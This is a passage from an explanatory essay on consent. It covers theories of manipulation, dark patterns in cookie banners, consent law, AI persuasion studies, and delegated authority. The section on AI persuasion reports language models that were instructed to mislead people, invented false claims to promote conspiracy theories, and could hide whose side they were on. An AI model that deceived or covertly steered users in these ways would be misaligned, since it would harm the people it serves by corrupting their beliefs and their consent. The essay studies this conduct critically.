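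Danielle Wenner, another critic, objects that this lets the rich buy control over the poor. Millum and Garnett agree that the poverty is unjust, but point out that cancelling the study would deprive poor people of its benefits. Their view implies that a participant's valid consent is little evidence that the deal is fair. But the alternative seems worse, because if desperate people could not give valid consent, they would lose the power to accept the offers they most need.

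### What manipulation is

Dr Khan is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague advises him to ask patients himself instead of leaving it to his staff. He should have a nurse show them into his office, keep them waiting as though seeing him were a privilege, and then ask them from behind his desk, in his white coat. People don't like to say no to doctors. Mandava and Millum (2013) use this case in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* to ask what is wrong with influence that involves neither threats nor lies.

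Manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, surveys most of the proposed definitions.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. Subliminal advertising would be the perfect example if it worked as well as people imagine. But some tactics seem manipulative even though they are open, as when a teenager nags his parents for a phone or a relative makes someone feel guilty for staying away at Christmas. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that a defender of this definition could reclassify such tactics as coercion. That seems implausible for the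 teenager, who isn't threatening anyone's rights.

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, such as truth for beliefs and fitting the situation for emotions, and a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of those ideals as the manipulator sees them. This describes Iago well, since he gives Othello false beliefs and groundless jealousy. It fits less well with Mark, a terrible cook in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats his lunch. Carola may believe nothing false, and if Mark means it, her alarm is appropriate. The account also doesn't clearly fit another of Klenk's examples, a politician who cares nothing for the environment but wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting it.

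Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King instead describe manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. This account also fits Mark and the teenager, but not Othello, because Iago puts no pressure on him. Most writers who discuss pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases but does not explain what the two have in common.

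Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The manipulator uses the other person's reasoning rather than switching it off, which helps to explain why people who discover they have been manipulated feel used. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) presents a case that is difficult for this view. Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques considers them calmly and kills himself. Gorin thinks that James has manipulated Jacques using only good arguments. Renzo could reply that Jacques had reasons to live and that James wanted him to miss them, but he would then have to specify whether the reasons that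 count depend on what a person believes.

Noggle's own later theory, also from 2025, is that manipulators get people to make mistakes. They trick people into a faulty belief or emotion, or pressure them into acting against their better judgement. This fits an adolescent who thinks smoking is stupid but gives in to his friends. It fits less well in another of Klenk's examples, where Taylor hates drinking but drinks to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house. He may have made no mistake if the room is worth it to him.

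According to Klenk, manipulators don't choose their method for its ability to reveal reasons to the other person. Mark, Iago and the politician all fit this description, and so does a cafeteria manager who puts the salad where pupils are most likely to take it. Klenk first called this failing "carelessness" but changed the word to "indifference" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, many manipulators plan very carefully. Klenk's account may be too broad. People who dress up for a job interview usually do it to get the job, whether or not the suit tells the employer anything useful, and few of us would call that manipulation.

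In his 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen gives up on defining manipulation and proposes a cluster view, on which an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how far it resembles operating a person like a machine. It might exploit a psychological weakness, lack transparency, have effects that the person doesn't want, or depart from what people expect in the situation, but none of these features is essential. This view accommodates the variety of the examples, but it also counts soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly as manipulative, and Cohen concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. That conclusion fits poorly with ordinary use of the word, which is usually an accusation.

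Dr Khan's plan comes out as manipulation on most of these accounts, though for different reasons:

| Account | Does Dr Khan manipulate his patients? |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Probably. Patients see the coat and the desk, but not why he keeps them waiting. |
| Trickery | Yes, if he thinks that pleasing a doctor is a poor reason to join a trial. |
| Pressure | Yes. He makes it awkward to refuse. |
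| Interference with reasons | Yes, if he means their deference to crowd out their reasons for or against the trial. |
| Induced mistake | Only if they agree against their better judgement, or attach too much weight to his approval. |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes. He picks the method because patients say yes to it, not because it helps them see why they should. |
| Cluster | To a considerable degree. He exploits a weakness and does not do so openly. |

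### Manipulation without intent

Dr Khan has a plan, but people can also be influenced without anyone planning it. Suppose an algorithm tries out different layouts, notifications and content on a website and keeps whatever gets more people to buy, vote or stay. It could easily end up with features that the designer never foresaw, but that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

Many philosophers hold that only something capable of forming intentions can manipulate. Marcia Baron points out that it would be odd to apologise for having manipulated someone without meaning to. If they are right, technology can make a manipulator more effective but cannot itself manipulate. But the required intention may be minimal. Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents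 to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to.

Several of the accounts above cannot cover the algorithm because they require intention. Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to make someone fall short of an ideal, Renzo's requires intentional interference, and Faden and Beauchamp define manipulation as intentional. The hidden-influence account might apply, since influence can be hidden without anyone hiding it, but it would miss an app that nags its users openly. The cluster view could count the algorithm as manipulative to some degree, because intention is only one feature among several.

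Klenk's account fits the algorithm much more easily because it depends only on why the method was selected. The algorithm keeps a notification because more people clicked on it, regardless of whether it showed anyone a good reason to click. This can be true of a system that has no beliefs about its users and no settled aims. "Indifference" is a better word than "negligence", which suggests a duty that software doesn't have. The account needs a limit, since a sunset that puts a house buyer in a good mood is also indifferent to her reasons. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* supplies one by restricting the question to influence that is not accidental.

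The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes another option, which is to trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. This has the advantage of identifying someone who can answer for it. But who is to blame may not matter for the user's consent, because a notification can keep her from understanding what she is agreeing to even if nobody meant to confuse her.

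### When manipulation invalidates consent

According to the Stanford entry, most medical ethicists think that manipulation undermines consent. On this view, if Dr Khan manipulates his patients, they haven't really consented. Mandava and Millum disagree. They distinguish whether the influence is wrong from whether the consent it produces is valid, two questions that people often treat as one.

They use "manipulation" for non-coercive influence that disrespects a person's autonomy, and they distinguish three forms of it:

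- Deceptive manipulation misleads someone about facts that bear on the decision. Bill sells Anne a bicycle that he says is in perfect condition, and on her first ride the brakes fail.
- Motivational manipulation gets someone to act on a desire that they would reject on reflection. A Hare Krishna devotee hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in the cause, but she feels bad about walking off with the flower, so she pays.
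- Circumstantial manipulation uses wrongful means to change someone's options. Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and "forgets" his wallet, knowing that John would hate to leave the bill unpaid.

All three are wrong to some extent, but a strong enough reason can outweigh the wrong. In an example from the Stanford entry, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems justified, but it would still have been better to find another way.

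To decide when consent fails, Mandava and Millum look at why coercion defeats it. They suggest that a threat invalidates consent at the point where we would stop holding the person responsible for what they did. We don't blame a cashier who empties the till for an armed robber, because he had no reasonable alternative. If we apply the same standard to manipulation, then the consent of someone who has capacity is invalid if the manipulator has either

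1. deceived them about facts relevant to the decision; or
2. left them with no reasonable alternative to agreeing.

Otherwise the consent is valid, even though the manipulator has wronged the person who gave it. This gives sensible results in the three examples. Anne didn't agree to buy a broken bicycle. The passer-by knew what she was paying for and could have walked on, so she can't demand her money back later as though the devotee had stolen it. John could have paid his half and left, so Peter has treated him badly but hasn't robbed him.

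By this criterion, Dr Khan's patients also give valid consent. They know that he is asking them to join a trial, he tells them what it involves, and they can say no. But he acts wrongly, because he plays on their wish to please him, and the trial doesn't justify it. Manipulation is justified only if the result is important enough and there is no less objectionable way to get it. If joining the trial would benefit the patients, he could tell them so instead. Mandava and Millum contrast this with a district in northern Ghana, where researchers could not work without first getting the local chief's approval. His approval may put some pressure on people to agree, but a valuable enough study could justify seeking it.

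How we should judge Dr Khan depends on what his patients think he is asking for. Relying on someone you trust is often a good way to decide. Mandava and Millum describe people in the same Ghanaian district who trust a local research centre because its earlier projects improved their health. A researcher who stresses his links with the centre does nothing wrong if his study is of the same kind, but he exploits their trust if he only wants publications. Patients normally defer to doctors because doctors recommend what is good for them. If a patient takes Dr Khan's request as medical advice, she is under the therapeutic misconception described earlier, and her consent may fail because she has misunderstood his request. The white coat makes this mistake more likely, so he ought to tell her plainly that he is not recommending the trial as treatment.

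The criterion also depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Mandava and Millum discuss a malaria trial in Kenya where medical students sought consent door to door. The local culture required people to grant a visitor almost any request. Some women were reluctant but didn't say so, and others agreed before the students had finished explaining. Mandava and Millum say consent could still be valid if the students continued this way, because refusal would remain a reasonable option even for people whose values strongly inclined them against it. But it is doubtful whether someone who has never seen a neighbour refuse a guest has that option in any useful sense. The same goes for a patient who believes Dr Khan will treat her worse if she says no, though he could give her a real alternative by telling her he won't.

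A more basic problem is that the criterion comes from coercion, which changes a person's options, whereas much manipulation changes how people choose among them. If a hypnotist could make someone sign a contract by saying a word, the signature surely wouldn't bind them, even though they had been told no lies and could in theory have put down the pen. Mandava and Millum can treat this as a loss of capacity, as they do with peer pressure so stressful that a woman can no longer weigh the pros and cons. But motivational manipulation always disturbs this weighing to some degree, so the criterion needs a threshold for how much disturbance is too much, and they don't provide one.

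There are good reasons to set that threshold high. If any disturbance were enough, a shop assistant who flattered a customer into buying a coat would have taken the customer's money without consent. People can also dismiss others' choices by calling them manipulated. Sarah Skwire thinks the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller do this in one of their books, where she finds them too quick to see manipulation when poorer people spend their money differently from economists.

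### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the nudge, a deliberate change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any option or making it much more costly. Some nudges give people information in a clearer form, while others depend on habits of thought that have little to do with the merits of the options. For example, patients seem more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die.

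Gorin imagines a doctor who uses this effect. Ms Jackson is ninety, has at most six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't life-threatening. Dr Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it but doesn't want to hurt her feelings, so he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, and she "refuses" it. Gorin thinks Rasmussin has manipulated her, because the wording changed her mind, rather than the facts. He has arguably also deceived her by letting her believe the decision was hers.

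The more common worry is about a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation and mentions only the survival rate. She can refuse, and he has told her nothing false, so her consent seems valid by Mandava and Millum's criterion. This is less certain on Bromwich and Millum's account, which counts withholding a fact that might sway the decision as fraud. A patient who hears that 90% survive can work out that 10% die, so in one sense the surgeon has withheld nothing. But if he leaves out the death rate because he expects it to change her answer, he is relying on her not to work it out. Her consent is probably valid if she understands that the operation could kill her. If the survival rate leaves her thinking that the operation is safe, she has missed a major risk, and her consent is invalid on Dougherty's view.

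Defenders of nudges often reply that some framing is unavoidable. A doctor has to give the survival rate or the death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. If people will be steered whatever anyone does, it may seem harmless to steer them on purpose. The Stanford entry answers with an example. Jones is on a crowded train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to shove a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones can't excuse the shove by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

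The reply defeats the argument as it stands, but it doesn't show that deliberate framing is always wrong. Jones could also have used his control over his elbows to bump people less. Similarly, a doctor who knows about the framing effect can give both figures, perhaps as the number of patients out of a hundred who live and who die. Gorin mentions a doctor who uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her own considered judgement, which her illness has made hard to act on. So to judge whether a deliberate choice of frame is wrong, we also need to know why the doctor chose it and whether the patient still understands her options.

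In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. It does help to imagine the doctor explaining herself to a patient. She could comfortably say that she gives both figures so that neither misleads him, but she could hardly say that she left one out in case it put him off.

Many nudges don't invalidate consent, even if they are manipulative. In 2011 Australia required tobacco companies to sell cigarettes in plain olive-green packets, because research had found that young people considered this the ugliest colour. Mandava and Millum think the policy is justified, but they count it as manipulation because the colour of a packet is no reason to smoke or not to smoke. Someone who buys the cigarettes anyway has plainly agreed to the purchase. A pupil who takes the salad because it was at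 eye level has also agreed to his choice, since he knows what it is and could take the chips instead.

Defaults, which take effect unless a person changes them, can strongly affect how many people agree. This alone doesn't make their consent invalid. If a patient sees that a form will share her records with researchers unless she unticks a box, and she leaves it ticked, she has a reasonable alternative and knows what she is allowing. The choice is still hers even if she made it out of laziness. But if she never notices the box, she has given no token of consent, and the question of whether she agreed freely doesn't arise. A default can also come with inadequate disclosure, for example if the hospital writes "improve our services" on the form when it means that it will sell her records.

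## How far interface design and AI persuasion change what people agree to

Websites in Europe routinely ask visitors for permission to store cookies, small files in the browser that often let advertising companies follow a visitor from site to site. EU law requires consent for any cookie that isn't strictly necessary for the service the visitor asked for. Since thousands of people see the same request, researchers can change one detail and measure how much the answers change.

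### Pre-ticked boxes and hidden buttons

For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues showed 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site different versions of its cookie notice. In one experiment, visitors could allow cookies by category, such as analytics or marketing, and the boxes started either empty or ticked. Among visitors who submitted a choice, 0.16% of the 1,239 shown empty boxes allowed everything, compared with 83.55% of the 1,380 shown ticked boxes. In records from a company that runs similar notices on 2,000 other websites, the figures were 5.6% with empty boxes and 98.8% with ticked ones.

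These percentages leave out everyone who ignored the notice. Among all visitors who saw ticked boxes, about 30% on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those who saw empty boxes. Many who accepted were probably just getting rid of the notice. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a notice said they did so because it annoyed them.

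Few sites now rely on pre-ticked boxes alone. More often, they show an "accept all" button on the first page and put "reject all" behind a link. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 popular British websites and found that half had no "reject all" button anywhere. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: visitors had to consent by a deliberate act, rejecting took no more clicks than accepting, and no optional box was ticked in advance. On an average site, reading about the companies that would receive a visitor's data would take about half an hour.

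Nouwens and colleagues then had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that showed them different consent banners as they browsed. Removing "reject all" from the banner's first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The exact figure is not very reliable because the group was small and mostly young and university-educated. Two larger experiments have since tested the same change.

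In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) describe a study they ran to inform France's data protection authority. They sent 3,947 people in France to three invented websites, telling them the study was market research. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) followed 563 Americans on 20 assigned websites and then through a week of ordinary browsing. Where possible, their browser extension passed each choice on to the real website, so the choices had consequences.

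| Experiment | Refusals with "reject" on the first page | Refusals with "reject" hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 40 people | 45% | 23% |
| Bielova and colleagues, 3,947 people (includes people who customised their choice) | 17% | 4% |
| Farronato and colleagues, 563 people on assigned sites | 24% | about 6% |
| Farronato and colleagues, ordinary browsing | 14% | about 5% |

Hiding the reject button cut refusals by half or more in every case. Bielova and colleagues mention one experiment, with 228 British users, that found no significant effect, but their own experiment is much larger. Not everyone who would have refused accepted instead. In Farronato and colleagues' study, acceptance rose by only 8 percentage points on assigned sites and 5 in ordinary browsing, because some people closed the banner or customised their settings. About 52% of participants believed that closing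 the banner rejected cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance.

Colour and order matter much less. Highlighting the "accept" button made no significant difference in France, and in the American study neither colour nor order raised acceptance by more than 4 points. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an audit of the top 500 German websites in which 86% of the banners with a "reject" option used visual design to favour acceptance, but most of that highlighting probably changes few answers.

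Habit may be one limit on how much a brighter "accept" button can change people's choices, since some would have pressed it anyway. Half of the French participants who accepted said they did so out of habit. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) points out that habit makes acceptance rates a poorer measure of a design's effect. When Bielova and colleagues highlighted the "decline" button instead, the share of people who refused or customised doubled to 34%, perhaps because the unfamiliar design made them stop and think. The banners also affected people's later choices on a neutral banner.

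### Agreeing without knowing it

Accepting cookies costs nothing up front, so people may not care enough to refuse. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, studied deceptive design, or dark patterns, in a choice that seemed to involve money. They falsely told American adults that they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy agency.

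When people could only accept or decline, 11% accepted. In a mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and anyone who wanted to decline had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data. Acceptance rose to 26%. An aggressive version added screens with countdown timers and a confusing final confirmation. Acceptance was 42%, or 37% if everyone who abandoned the survey is counted as having declined.

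The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one did not. On a scale of 1 to 7, people rated how free they had felt to refuse at 5.8 for the mild version and 6.2 for the plain one. So a design can more than double acceptances while leaving people feeling almost as free to refuse.

A second experiment with 3,777 people tested more tricks, including small print, false urgency and a double negative. Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 made no significant difference to acceptance. Most people said they were likely to cancel after the free month, in which case the price hardly mattered, so this is weak evidence that they weren't weighing the offer at all. The tricks had more effect on people with no education beyond high school, whose acceptance rate rose from 7% to 18%, compared with a rise from 18% to 22% among graduates.

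The double negative gives the clearest evidence about consent. Half the participants had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the free plan. A third answered yes, which counted as accepting, but only half of those people later said they had accepted. Like the nurse's patient who mishears the question and says yes, the others had given a token of consent without knowing it, so they had not consented.

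### What one click shows

Most cookie experiments do not ask people what they think they agreed to, but Bielova and colleagues' figures can show how much a single click reveals about what a person wants.

Suppose 100 visitors behave like the French participants. With the accept and refuse buttons both on the first page, 83 accept and 17 refuse or customise. With refusal moved to a second page, 96 accept and 4 refuse or customise. If the change makes nobody more likely to refuse, 83 people accept under both layouts, 4 refuse or customise under both, and 13 accept only when refusal is on the second page. About one in seven of the 96 acceptances therefore comes from someone who would have refused or customised if both buttons had been on the first page, and the website's operator cannot tell which ones.

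The neutral banner is not a perfect measure of people's wishes either. In the same study, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, which is far more than the 17% who refused or customised. Suppose that 31 of the 100 visitors feel this way, and make the assumption most favourable to the banners, that everyone who refuses or customises is one of them. Then:

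- before anyone clicks, 69% of the visitors are people who do not object to all data sharing;
- among those who accept on the neutral banner, at most 83% are such people (69 out of 83);
- among those who accept when refusal is hidden, at most 72% are such people (69 out of 96).

Nearly everyone accepts the second banner, whatever they think about their data, so a click on it gives the website almost no new information about that attitude.

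The survey came after the website visits and asked about data in general, so some of the 31 may have preferred to accept on a particular site. Still, 78% of those who declined were satisfied with their choice, compared with 48% of those who accepted, which suggests that some people's clicks didn't match what they wanted. But regretting a choice does not make it invalid, as with the pierced lip in the first section.

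The calculation also doesn't show that 13 people gave invalid consent. Declining took people up to 17 seconds on the banner that hid the option. A visitor who guesses that "customise my choices" leads to a way of refusing, but can't be bothered to look, isn't deceived and has a reasonable alternative, so the consent is valid by Mandava and Millum's criterion.

The case is different when a visitor thinks refusing is impossible. Some of Nouwens and colleagues' participants felt that the pop-up had forced them to accept, though they could have refused on the second page. In Utz and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 94 people who said what "decline" would do expected it to block them from the site. If the layout creates or exploits such a belief, the site has misled the visitor about whether they may refuse, and the consent is doubtful at best. Whether a click is valid consent can therefore depend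 on what the visitor believes about refusing.

### Where the law draws the line

A website has no practical way to find out what each visitor believed, so the law mostly regulates how the site asks for consent.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so merely continuing to browse does not count. The definition covers voluntariness, scope, information and the token of consent. The regulation also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

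Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain its rules, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that it had not counted under the previous law either. The case concerned an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box for cookies. The court reasoned that if a visitor leaves the tick in place, nobody can tell whether they agreed or never noticed the box.

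The court's rule is stricter than the view in the last section, on which a patient who sees a ticked box and leaves it ticked has agreed. The rule disregards consent given this way. Utz and colleagues' figures support it, because hardly anyone ticks the boxes when they start unticked, while most people who submit a choice leave pre-ticked boxes as they are. A box left ticked is therefore very poor evidence of agreement.

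Regulators have since acted against hidden "reject" buttons. French decisions indicate that a banner must offer a way to refuse on its first page, and *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that Google was fined €150 million because its "reject" option appeared only after a further click. The rules on colour are less settled. Britain's data protection authority has treated a banner that emphasises "agree" over "reject" as breaking the rules, while France's recommends identical buttons but does not require them. Given the experiments, it makes sense to address hidden buttons first.

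Enforcement seems to help somewhat. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) tracked 2,400 websites for nine months and found that, after enforcement actions, visible "reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common and pre-ticked boxes became 4.8 points less common. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act also restricts dark patterns.

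California's privacy statute provides that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". It defines a dark pattern as an interface designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. A company therefore can't defend itself by showing that it told no lies. Strahilevitz thinks this matters because trick questions and false scarcity usually amount to fraud, but obstruction and nagging rarely do.

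It is hard to say when an effect on choice becomes "substantial", so Strahilevitz proposes a symmetry test. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when people decline, it should also ask when they accept. If it advertises how many people accepted an offer, it should show the number who refused just as prominently. He would allow exceptions for options that few people want. The test is easy to apply and catches the hidden "reject" button, but a banner could pass it by hiding both buttons equally well or by describing both options in terms that nobody understands.

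Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. The ban covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that lied to get a customer's shopping history would probably fall outside the ban, because the harm is small. The customer's consent could still be invalid under the GDPR, because it would not be informed.

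All of these rules protect the person's own decision, which is not always the same as giving people what they want. Farronato and colleagues estimate that, if every website has to ask separately, people are best off with a banner that shows all the options and treats closing it as acceptance, because most people would rather accept. This argument relies on hypothetical consent, and a person who closes the banner believing that this rejects cookies has not agreed to them, even if the average visitor gains. Farronato and colleagues expect a much larger gain from a single browser setting, mainly because it would save time, and 62% of their participants said they would prefer browser-level controls. A single setting would also replace dozens of hurried clicks with one decision that people might think about, though it would have to cover websites they had never heard of.

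### AI systems that argue

A chatbot can answer a visitor's objections, which a cookie banner with a hidden button can't do. Experiments since 2025 have measured how much these answers change people's minds.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. While answering, 354 quiz takers chatted with another person and 354 with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each partner had instructions to steer the quiz taker to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

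Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice 67.5% of the time and human persuaders' advice 59.9% of the time. The figures were 88.6% and 85.1% when the advice was right, and 45.7% and 35.4% when it was wrong, so Claude's advantage over humans was larger in misleading people than in helping them. Unlike the human persuaders' influence, Claude's declined over the course of the quiz, perhaps because people noticed that some of its advice was bad. The model is now old, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

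Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised people's belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and had similar effects.

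The model was much less accurate when it argued for a theory. In the first experiment, an automated fact-check rated 26.5% of its claims as false, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one. But people rated its arguments as better and more informative when it argued for the theory, and thought it about equally unbiased either way.

Costello and colleagues then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. Most of the misleading effect had therefore come from false claims, although some of it remained. A model can also mislead with true statements, as a surgeon can by mentioning only the survival rate.

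In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from rules or from consequences. Their judgments moved towards the chatbot's approach, and most of the shift remained two weeks later. But a lasting belief may still be open to correction. After Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level.

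The chatbots in these experiments argued openly, but Liu and colleagues didn't tell quiz takers whether their partner had instructions to help or mislead them on a given question, and Costello and colleagues told participants only afterwards that the model had misled them. Neither study had a comparison group that knew from the start, so the results don't show how much the secrecy added to the persuasion.

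### Size, accuracy and concealment

These results are easier to connect with consent if we consider separately how much the persuader influenced people, whether what it told them was true, and what it withheld.

The size of an effect doesn't settle whether consent is valid. Good information and good arguments should change decisions, and an honest argument can convince more people than a lie. The most effective banner in the French cookie study hid nothing and mentioned tracking on its buttons. The share of people who refused or customised rose from 17% to 47%, a much bigger change than hiding the "decline" button produced. The wording was loaded, but it told people something true and relevant that many of them had not been thinking about.

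The size of an effect matters when consent has some other defect, because it shows how many decisions the defect affected. On the view defended earlier, a lie that changes almost nobody's answer leaves most people's consent intact, but a more effective lie undermines the consent of more people.

Accuracy affects validity much more directly. Consent is normally invalid when someone agrees because a chatbot gave them a false account of what they were agreeing to, and whoever is responsible had reason to expect this. Costello and colleagues' results give companies good reason to expect that a model told to persuade customers, but not told to stick to the truth, may invent evidence and that the inventions will work. Adding an instruction to be truthful removed most of the misleading effect, so leaving it out looks like negligence.

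Whether concealment invalidates consent depends on what the persuader conceals. Suppose a phone company's assistant asks a customer to share her location history. If it says that the company wants the data for advertising and gives her honest reasons to agree, her consent is valid, however persuasive the assistant is. If it falsely claims that her maps will stop working unless she agrees, her consent is invalid. Now suppose everything it tells her about the data is true, but it presents itself as an independent adviser when the company has set it up to get as many customers as possible to agree. She understands what she is sharing and can refuse. By Mandava and Millum's criterion, the validity of her consent then depends on whether the adviser's loyalty is relevant to her decision. It usually is, because people weigh advice by whose side they think the adviser is on. If she agreed mainly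 because she trusted the assistant, the company has deceived her about the reason she acted on.

A hidden aim also makes other defects harder to correct. Costello and colleagues could reverse the false beliefs because they told participants that the model had misled them. A customer who never learns that the adviser was working for the company has no reason to check what it told her or to withdraw her consent.

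Falsehood is the clearest threat to valid consent in these studies, and concealment is a threat when it hides something the person would take into account. None of the AI studies tests this directly, because they mostly measured quiz answers and opinions, such as belief in a conspiracy theory, and changing an opinion doesn't give anyone permission to do anything.

Luguri and Strahilevitz's double-negative experiment is a better model because the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had accepted the offer. An AI version could compare a chatbot making the same offer honestly, with its aim hidden, and with false claims. Researchers could then ask participants what they thought they had permitted and give them an easy chance to withdraw.

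## How the power to consent passes to another person

People can arrange for others to give or refuse consent for them. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, describes a landowner who is about to travel round the world and wants to sell her land, Greenacre, as soon as possible. She signs a power of attorney, a document that lets a broker sell the land for her and sign everything the sale requires.

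The landowner is the principal and the broker is her delegate, whom lawyers call an agent. The broker does more than carry a message. In a Longfellow poem that Kleinberger also uses, Miles Standish asks John Alden to tell Priscilla how Standish feels about her. Alden only passes on what Standish has already decided, whereas the broker has to choose between offers that the landowner may never see. The sale therefore involves two acts of consent: the landowner authorizes the broker, and the broker later agrees to a sale with a buyer.

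For the second consent to bind the landowner as her own, five conditions have to hold:

1. The grant is valid. It isn't if the broker got her signature by telling her that the document only let him show people round.
2. The power is one that she can delegate. If she also asks him to make her will, nothing he signs will be her will, since most legal systems require people to make their own.
3. The act is within the scope of the grant. The broker can't sell her house in town as well.
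4. She hasn't revoked the grant. If she rings from Lisbon to call off the sale, he has to stop.
5. The buyer hasn't obtained the broker's agreement by fraud or threats. A buyer who forges a soil report to make the land look contaminated, and so gets it cheaply, does not have her consent.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law sometimes binds a principal even when one of these conditions fails. It does so by distinguishing actual from apparent authority, which differ in whose reasonable belief counts, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a delegate has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done towards him, that she wants him to take the action. He has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that he is authorised and can trace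 that belief to something the principal said or did.

Suppose the power of attorney sets no minimum price, but the landowner privately tells the broker not to accept less than $500,000. The broker sells for $450,000 to a buyer who has read the document and doesn't know about the limit. The broker had no actual authority to accept that price, but he had apparent authority, so the sale binds the landowner. She can still complain about the broker, who had a duty to stay within his instructions. If he had invented the arrangement and she had done nothing to suggest that he spoke for her, the buyer could not use apparent authority to hold her to the sale.

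Even actual authority doesn't require the principal to want what the delegate does. Kleinberger's example is Henry II, who exclaimed in frustration, "Will nobody rid me of this troublesome cleric?" Four barons overheard him and killed Thomas Becket. On Kleinberger's reading, they acted as the king's agents if they interpreted him reasonably, whatever he privately meant. Agency makes Henry answerable for the killing, but it doesn't make the killing permissible, because he couldn't permit it on Becket's behalf.

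Apparent authority is likewise best understood as a rule about who should bear a loss. The landowner created the misleading impression, so it is fairer for her to lose $50,000 than for an innocent buyer to lose the land. But this doesn't show that she agreed to the price, just as apparent consent in tort law doesn't show that someone really consented.

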